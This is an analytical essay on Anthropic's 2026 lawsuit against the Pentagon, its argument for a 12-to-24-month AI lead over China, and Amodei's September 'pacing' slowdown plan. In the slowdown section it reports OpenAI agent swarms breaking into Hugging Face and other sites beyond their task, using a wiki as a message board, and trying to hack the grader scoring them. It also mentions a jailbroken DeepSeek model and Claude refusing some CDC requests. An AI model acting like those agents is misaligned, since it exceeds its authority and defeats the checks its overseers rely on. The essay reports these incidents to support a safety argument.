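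In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. To show that an American company met this definition, the government relied on a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By August the government had backed away from this argument, because Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

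The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. It based this largely on the company's criticism in the press, and its evidence included Amodei's January essay. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond before punishing it. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors to do business with the company. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

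Lin thought the government's other dealings with Anthropic showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael had kept negotiating after calling the company hostile. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. According to news reports at the time, the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos.

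On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular overreach" at the same hearing, dissented.

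The two rulings rest partly on different facts. Lin emphasised that Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it. Katsas was concerned with design, which Anthropic controls whenever it trains a new model. The Pentagon would want new models, and it tests each one before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

In 2025 Claude had already turned down some requests from the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. The incident makes it plausible that a future Claude would decline some military tasks. But neither the incident nor Anthropic's open refusal makes secret sabotage likely, since a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing.

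The rulings concern different laws, so both can be in force at once. Lin struck down Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had almost finished replacing Claude in classified work.

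On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, noting that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands unless the court changes the September ruling.

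The argument for a democratic lead in AI depends on courts being able to check the government, and in this dispute they did so only partly. Judge Lin first ruled against the sanctions within a month and later struck most of them down. But agencies had stopped using Claude within days, and the Pentagon had time to replace it while the cases continued. Neither lawsuit was about whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human approval.

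### Whether Anthropic refused or overruled the government

Anthropic's defenders believe it refused to help a government concentrate power. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used Anthropic's AI, and officials often interpret surveillance law in secret. When Anthropic declined, the president threatened it with criminal consequences and his defense secretary tried to cut it off from much of the economy. If AI replaces the soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, the people who make the AI may be among the few left who can refuse.

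Many groups sided with Anthropic in court. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to file a supporting brief (*Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, 2026). So did 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A group could support Anthropic in court without agreeing with its limits. A trade group, for example, might want looser rules on military AI but still fear that its members could be punished next.

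In critics' view, Amodei, an unelected executive, urged an elected government to arm itself with AI, sold it the AI, and then tried to overrule it. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief on the government's side in Washington. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that it can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Eastman (2026) similarly wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

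The critics' best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But a commander under attack may not have time to call a supplier, and even a generous exception would have needed a company official's approval.

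Still, Anthropic did not overrule the government in any ordinary sense. It blocked no operation, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours. The critics' stronger point is that a few executives decided for Anthropic, whereas when soldiers refuse an order, thousands of people each decide for themselves. Those executives could next refuse something that voters want, such as help for an ally under attack, and voters could not remove them. Amodei can hardly dismiss this concern, since he lists AI companies among the actors he fears.

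Altman wrote in posts from the spring of 2026 that the democratic process should decide, rather than private companies. When OpenAI explained its Pentagon agreement, it likewise called for "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". But it also said that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards for military work, that it kept full discretion over its filters, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. So OpenAI can refuse the government too. It mostly tied its limits to existing law, whereas Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind.

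Congress could settle much of this. Amodei asked for legislation in his essay, and Thayer wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war. If Congress clearly banned AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply whichever company the Pentagon bought from, and "all lawful uses" would exclude such surveillance. Without such a law, the limits depend on the terms each supplier will accept. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's terms because he had other suppliers. If every frontier company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or force a company to comply, and the critics' complaint about a private veto would have been much stronger.

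## Anthropic's 2026 case for a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic published its most detailed case for an American lead, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, on 14 May 2026, while it was still suing the Pentagon. It put the existing lead over China at several months or more, and thought the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that President Trump was in China at the time and Congress was debating export controls. In June Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which described a coalition to hold the lead and proposed limits on what its member governments could do with AI.

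### Two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and curbed distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. A few companies, all in the United States, make the most capable models, and American AI is the backbone of the world economy. The advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

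In the second scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by putting AI into its economy, army and security services faster than democracies do. Its hackers get further into critical infrastructure in most countries, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to poorer countries. The democracies' lead in models is about the same as Anthropic's estimate for May 2026, but the situation is more dangerous because AI will be much more powerful by then.

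Anthropic cautions that the word "race", which it also uses itself, can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes an ongoing contest on four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- Global distribution: whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
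- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front, partly because better models win more users, and says little about resilience. Resilience, as defined, is an odd measure of success for democracies because a government could do well on it by suppressing protest.

The second scenario depends on China adopting AI faster. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. He also doubts that any army will absorb AI quickly. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability in "weeks, not years", but Ding's research found that electricity took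 decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

If Ding is right, a two-year lead matters less than it seems, because the follower will have equally good models long before the leader's army has learned to use the first ones. Anthropic has a good counterexample in software security. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A short lead could therefore matter a great deal in hacking, where people can use a new model the day they get it, and much less in a navy.

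One of Ding's readers complained that he had hardly considered recursive self-improvement. Ding had mentioned it, but his example was a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". The example shows that organisations need time to adjust to AI, though a more capable model might leave less to clean up.

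### How more chips could produce a lasting lead

A company with more chips can train bigger models and run more experiments. Most ideas for improving a model fail, so a company that can test a thousand will find more good ones than a company that can test a hundred. Each good idea makes all of the company's chips more productive, as if it had bought more of them. This is why Anthropic calls better algorithms "both a function and a multiplier of compute", and denies that Chinese companies can make up for missing chips with clever methods. As AI does more of the research, having more chips will also mean having more researchers, which speeds up the cycle.

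Anthropic's best-known figure is that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches the same figure by multiplying the performance of each company's chips by the number it might make. It assumes two million chips for Huawei and 6.75 million for Nvidia. This is generous to Huawei, since one million chips fits the high end of public estimates better and would put its computing power below 3 percent of Nvidia's.

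Epoch AI, a research group, got a similar result more recently by estimating how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can obtain. This stacked memory keeps an AI chip supplied with data, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and 6 percent at most.

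The figure is solid, but it compares one year's output from two companies and leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle in or rent abroad. For the two countries overall, Anthropic cites "one study" in which the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthens its restrictions. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that the ratio is already between 9 and 12 to 1, so tighter controls would mostly protect an existing advantage.

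The advantage needed protecting because Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a slightly older but still powerful chip. CNAS (2026) calculated that China could buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s under the rule that followed in January. That is about as much raw processing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

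These ratios can be roughly converted into months. McGuire reports that the compute used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, it takes about 20 months to grow elevenfold. If an American company had 11 times as much compute for its best model as an otherwise equal Chinese rival, the rival would be about 20 months behind, which is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months.

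But the ratio was already about 10 to 1 in the spring of 2026, which by the same calculation gives a lead of 19 months. Anthropic's own estimate of the lead was only "at least several months", so something had closed much of the gap.

Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of the export controls. In February it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. Alibaba and ByteDance also reportedly train their main models on American chips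 in Southeast Asian data centres, which Anthropic says the controls do not cover.

Another possible explanation is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how good its best model can be. American chips are divided among several competing companies and serve customers around the world, but China would need only enough chips in one place to train one very good model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a frontier model could need millions by 2030. Until then, a country with a tenth of America's compute could stay close by concentrating it. A crackdown on smuggling and distillation would make this harder but not impossible, so the lead might grow less than Anthropic hopes.

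China would then have fewer chips left to run its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the American advantage lies in this capacity to run models. If AI systems work like "virtual employees", a country with ten times its rival's compute can employ ten times as many, even if the rival's models are equally good. On this view, the United States could gain a large economic advantage without being a year or two ahead in models.

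In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Moonshot then let anyone download it, though Anthropic had written in May that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open release. Anthropic told Washington that month that its Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through distillation, and asked for tighter controls, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

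That may be correct, but it makes the theory hard to test, because Anthropic can attribute a wide gap to chips and a narrow one to cheating. A better test would be to shut down the fraudulent accounts and offshore computing for a year and see whether the gap grows.

### For and against tighter export controls

Defenders of export controls think chips are America's one clear advantage. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could make on its own until 2028 or 2029. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also expects compute to be decisive, because scale matters more and more in frontier AI.

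There is evidence that civilian technology also reaches the Chinese army. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on military procurement documents, found that the army was acquiring advanced American chips, as well as models that Chinese companies had trained on such chips or distilled from American models. This evidence is the best reason for export controls that doesn't depend on a forecast about 2028.

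The forecast matters a great deal to critics. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that a government must weigh the advantage it protects against the harm to other interests, such as American companies' position in world markets. Ding adds that the controls may push China to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains, which would give Washington no leverage. China won't have time to do that if powerful AI arrives in two years, but if it takes ten, the United States may have lost its leverage by then because of the controls. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei was predicting powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, while the new paper looks to 2028.

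Besides the controls, limited capital also holds Chinese companies back, according to Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

To balance sales against security, Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for a fixed ratio of American to Chinese chips, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, and letting American companies sell whatever fits within it. The Biden administration had wanted "as large of a lead as possible." A fixed ratio would cap the American advantage in chips. Anthropic's plan has no such cap, and in its better scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. The ratio would also be hard to measure. Estimates of how many chips Huawei would make in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000, so a government could miss its target by a long way without knowing it.

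### Whether a wide lead makes AI safer

Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety. Companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate in case their own side falls behind. A wide lead leaves time to be careful. If thorough testing delayed a model by six months, a country with a three-month lead would fall three months behind, while one with an 18-month lead would still be a year ahead.

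Much of Anthropic's evidence is about how careful Chinese companies are now. Only 3 of the 13 leading companies had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. When testers at a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, but they don't show that American companies become more careful as their lead grows.

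American companies also race each other. If Anthropic and OpenAI are weeks apart, either can lose its customers by delaying six months, however far behind China is. A wide lead over China would help with safety only if the companies agreed to use the time for it, or the government made them. Ding is "not convinced" that a large lead produces safer outcomes, and cites research in which adding competitors makes a race more dangerous in some conditions and less in others.

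Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and it also thinks these talks have the best prospects when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". A country that is far behind might accept limits in return for help or access, or it might suspect that the limits are meant to keep it behind. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. This history is evidence against Anthropic's claim, though it covers only one rivalry.

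The way the United States gets its lead could also make agreement harder. Ding expects tougher chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if governments want to use the chips themselves to verify compliance. China has little reason to accept a monitoring system built into chips it isn't allowed to buy. Ding concedes that the controls might still be justified, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback. In September, when Amodei again called for curbs on China's AI, the Chinese foreign ministry publicly objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This is weak evidence that talks would fail, because a ministry can object in public and still negotiate in private.

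A lead over China does not stop a country from losing control of its own AI. In his June essay, Amodei says he wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay also covers how society should withstand these threats, but Anthropic admits this part is "far less developed" for loss of control and automated research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It contains detailed measures against biological threats and cyberattacks, but only a general call for the ability to detect and shut down AI that has gone wrong.

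In its May paper, Anthropic expects frontier models to "help build their own successors", which would turn an advantage in chips into a lasting lead. Amodei's June essay proposes that the government test models for automated research and block them if the danger is unacceptable. A regulator who followed that proposal might have to slow the process that the May paper relies on for a lasting lead.

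### The coalition

In the June essay, Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons and thinks it may change world politics even more. He had a three-year lead in mind when he compared medieval swordsmen with Second World War Marines. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and in its better scenario that lead is still growing. By Amodei's comparison, the coalition could be approaching the point where nobody outside it could resist.

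His coalition builds on the entente strategy of 2024 with more detailed terms. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to keep both from adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, approve each other's AI-designed medicines faster, and cooperate if AI caused unemployment that spread across borders. They would also use AI to defend one another, sharing intelligence and producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing capacity for the whole group.

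Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants in the United States. Democracies would join first, then countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards in exchange for the benefits. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

Sharing chips freely would spread power more widely than selling access to American models, because a member with its own chips and equipment could train its own models. Anthropic's paper from the month before, however, asks Washington to promote exports of American AI and welcomes "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad. In June Amodei described the urge to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" as an instinct left over from the internet age. The coalition is a partnership if members share the means of making AI, but members that mostly buy the results from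 American companies depend on the United States almost as much as outsiders would.

In 2026, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models (American Action Forum, *Beyond Chips*). The curbs on Fable and Mythos were brief and meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...*). Security may have been a good reason, but a foreign bank or hospital that relied on those models would have lost them through a decision in which its own government had no vote.

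The Decoder calls the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because Amodei treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of similar democracies that excludes autocracies. He could answer that the Cold War's alliances protected many democracies, and that his would let former adversaries join. His plan would also be stricter than those alliances, which included dictatorships, if members enforced the ban on repression. The UAE, for example, would have to change how it treats dissidents before it could join.

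Ding raises a more fundamental objection, that AI doesn't divide into American and Chinese halves. Perplexity, an American search company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and once offered a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove the censorship. A coalition that wanted to separate the two sides would have to break many such connections, including some that let democracies use Chinese models on terms the democracies set.

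### Who would enforce the safeguards

In the same essay, Amodei proposes four limits on governments:

- Fully autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the judiciary might hold an "off switch", the weapons might learn in training to respond to legitimate oversight, or both.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, either in the army or in the police. They may use them against foreign adversaries.
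- Agencies should no longer be able to buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government is using against them.

These are more concrete than the limits in his January essay. An off switch would also address his worry in that essay that too few people would control the weapons, because someone outside the chain of command could stop them.

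However, the judges' switch has to work when a president decides to ignore the courts. The defence department would presumably build and maintain the weapons, so it could disconnect the switch in advance. An enemy who faked a court order could also use the switch to turn off the army during a war. Training the weapons to obey lawful authority avoids the risk of disconnection, because the refusal to follow unlawful orders is part of the model. But the developers must then decide whom the weapons should obey when the president and a court disagree, and nobody can fully check what a model has learned.

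The Pentagon would probably resist such training. It has already persuaded a federal appeals court that it could reasonably fear Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design. A law requiring weapons to refuse unlawful orders would at least leave this decision to Congress instead of a company.

The right to AI advice is easier to enforce, because the people it protects can go to court themselves, and a judge can throw out a case if the government had the better AI. But it works only when people know the government is acting against them, and someone under secret surveillance wouldn't know to ask for the advice. The government would also be unlikely to hand over a classified model.

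Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for the four risks he wants companies to test for. Concentration of power isn't one of them, so a model that was excellent at finding dissidents could pass all the tests.

Other countries would have few ways to hold a member to the rules. Amodei writes that each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and he proposes no inspectors, court or procedure for expulsion. The obvious penalty is to withhold chips, which the United States could do to a small member quite easily. If the United States itself turned AI on its citizens, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could in theory hold back their parts of the supply chain, but they rely on American military protection, and the coalition's promise of mutual defence would make them rely on it more.

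The United States would not meet the standard today either. Amodei says that current law leaves the data loophole open and that existing limits on using the military at home need strengthening. The coalition would have to exempt the United States, its leading member, at first or wait for Congress to act.

Amodei forecasts powerful AI within perhaps a year or two and complains that Congress can take several years to act, which leaves little time. But he gives no deadline for the safeguards, and doesn't propose holding back the classified computing or the drones until the safeguards are law. A defender could say that chip controls have to come first, because a country can pass a law later but may never regain a lost lead. However, a law restricting these weapons will be harder to pass once the government has them. The Commerce Department can tighten the limits on chip sales with a new rule,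 as it loosened them in January. A ban on using autonomous weapons at home needs both houses of Congress and the signature of the president it would restrain, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

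## The September 2026 slowdown plan and its limit, the lead over China

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Companies could keep training models under this approach, which he called pacing. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day. But Amodei did not want China to lead, so he proposed that companies in democracies slow down only as much as the American lead allowed. Part 2, published on 30 November, outlines legislation.

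### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January, Amodei thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026) pointed out his change of position in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, when the French journal Le Grand Continent printed the full text of his September essay calling for a slowdown.

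Amodei gave two reasons for the slowdown plan. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and he thought this self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked for the attack, which had nothing to do with the agents' task. They also tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

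The break-in at one company was not an isolated incident, though it doesn't show that agents could keep control of the internet while everyone tried to remove them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) lists other places that OpenAI's agents reached that summer, including a Medicare statistics portal and a German software wiki, which they used as a message board. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

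He also thought companies could now make good use of extra time. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

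### The three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would let outsiders, such as the testing organisation METR, work inside it with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with evaluators by November. Puel said it was the first time an AI company had made such a commitment alone, but thought the measures modest.

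The evaluators also matter for the rest of the plan, because a company that promises to slow down can secretly carry on, and its competitors can't tell unless someone independent can check.

Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In Part 2 he proposed putting much of this into law. He added mandatory risk assessments to the outside testing and the power to block dangerous models that he had proposed in June.

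Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". China matters most, and checking its compliance would be hard. Using similar evaluators there would mean having foreigners work inside companies such as DeepSeek, and American companies would probably have to admit Chinese evaluators in return. The two governments have started with something much smaller, White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in Part 2.

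Governments and companies don't have to take the steps strictly in order, but the domestic slowdown would probably come well before any agreement with China. That is why the American lead matters so much to the plan.

### The China condition

In the September essay, as Bauschard summarises it, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thought this would be a "grave danger" because the Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies were working to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he thought, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

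Under this condition, American companies can together use the time their lead gives them to work on safety. Once China catches up, they can't extend the slowdown, however worrying their latest tests are.

This reason for wanting a lead differs from the one Amodei gave in 2024, when he wanted democracies to gain military superiority and set terms. A person who fears concentrated power may find it easier to accept, because the lead shrinks when companies use it to work on safety. But Amodei doesn't want the lead to shrink. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also repeated Anthropic's call for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly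 over the next 3-5 years".

The two halves of the plan fit together as a simple sum:

*new lead = old lead + time China loses − time American companies spend*

Suppose that American companies start six months ahead and spend four months on safety over the next year. If export controls delay Chinese companies by three months in that year, the lead falls only to five months. If the controls delay them by four months, American companies can spend four months on safety every year without reducing their lead.

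Amodei expected the controls to widen the lead over three to five years, but he feared a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months. Companies would therefore need much of the extra time before the controls had provided it.

### How many waits the lead would cover

Part 2 proposes a specific delay, which makes it possible to put numbers on the budget. A company that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The delay is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

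Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's May estimate of "at least several months" compares the best systems on each side, which is closest to what the China condition is about. But the estimate is a minimum, and Anthropic campaigns for a wider lead.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This is the most recent estimate, but it leaves out unreleased models on either side. A model distilled from an American one may also do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work.

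Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares open-weight models with the frontier, so its estimate is not strictly about China. It covers only cybersecurity, but hacking is one of the dangers that pacing is meant to reduce, and an advantage there could matter more than a higher average score.

The table converts these estimates into waits, counting a month as 30 days. The calculation assumes that every wait delays American progress by its full length while China continues at its usual speed. Anthropic gave no exact number, so the table uses four months for "several".

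| Estimate of the lead | Days | Waits of 60 days | Waits of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all abilities: "at least several months" | 120 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Raschka, general benchmarks: about 3 months | 90 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity: 6 to 7 months | 180 to 210 | 3 to 3.5 | 2 to 2.3 |

On these assumptions, the lead would cover between one and three full 90-day waits. A company that trained two much stronger models a year and waited each time would use up six months of the lead annually. China would catch up during the first year if Raschka's figure is right. With Epoch AI's figure, the American lead would be down to a month at most by the end of that year.

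A cautious government would base its plan on the shortest plausible estimate of its lead over China. If officials believe the lead is six months and slow down for that long, but the lead was only three, China ends up three months ahead, which is the outcome Amodei most wants to avoid. If they make the opposite mistake, they give up three months of safety work that they had time for.

The time available for a slowdown is also short compared with the "year or two" that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. A lead of three to seven months covers at most a little over half of one year. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would be long enough, but using all of it would leave the two countries level. To slow down for that long and stay ahead, the United States would have to slow China down a great deal or persuade it to slow down as well.

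### What a wait would really cost

The table probably overstates how much each wait delays progress. During those 60 to 90 days, a company's researchers can still work with their older models, so progress slows but doesn't stop.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the rule's effect with a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a company's models, which he considered generous. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

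If Lifland is right, a three-month lead would cover the delay up to the automation of AI research, with about a month to spare, but not the delay up to the later milestone. A lead of six or seven months would cover both. The rule would use up less of the lead than the table suggests, but the delay would still be long compared with the lowest estimate of the lead.

A wait that gives up less of the lead also adds less safety. A rule that delays dangerous abilities by two months shortens the lead by two months and gives everyone two more months to prepare, far less than a delay of a year or two would. The wait also lets researchers examine a new model before it influences the next one. They might find that it cheats or hides its intentions, and keep those faults from spreading to its successor.

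Anthropic's own commitment is smaller still. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on better models. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated that 14-day waits would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies kept them up. He estimated that the pretraining delay would set it back by only two or three days, because other research continues during the delay, though he thought this figure was slightly too low.

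Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the offer. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, and had understood Amodei to be suggesting 50 km/h. After Part 2, he revised Amodei's suggested speed to 85 km/h. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, in which case a 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks.

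In Anthropic's defence, it described the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step. A company that waits alone falls behind American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so it can't be expected to wait as long as it would under a law that bound everyone. But 14 days is still too short to do much about the dangers Amodei described in September.

### Whether compute gives America more time

Parrack argues that counting months misses the main American advantage. By his figures, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he estimates the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models.

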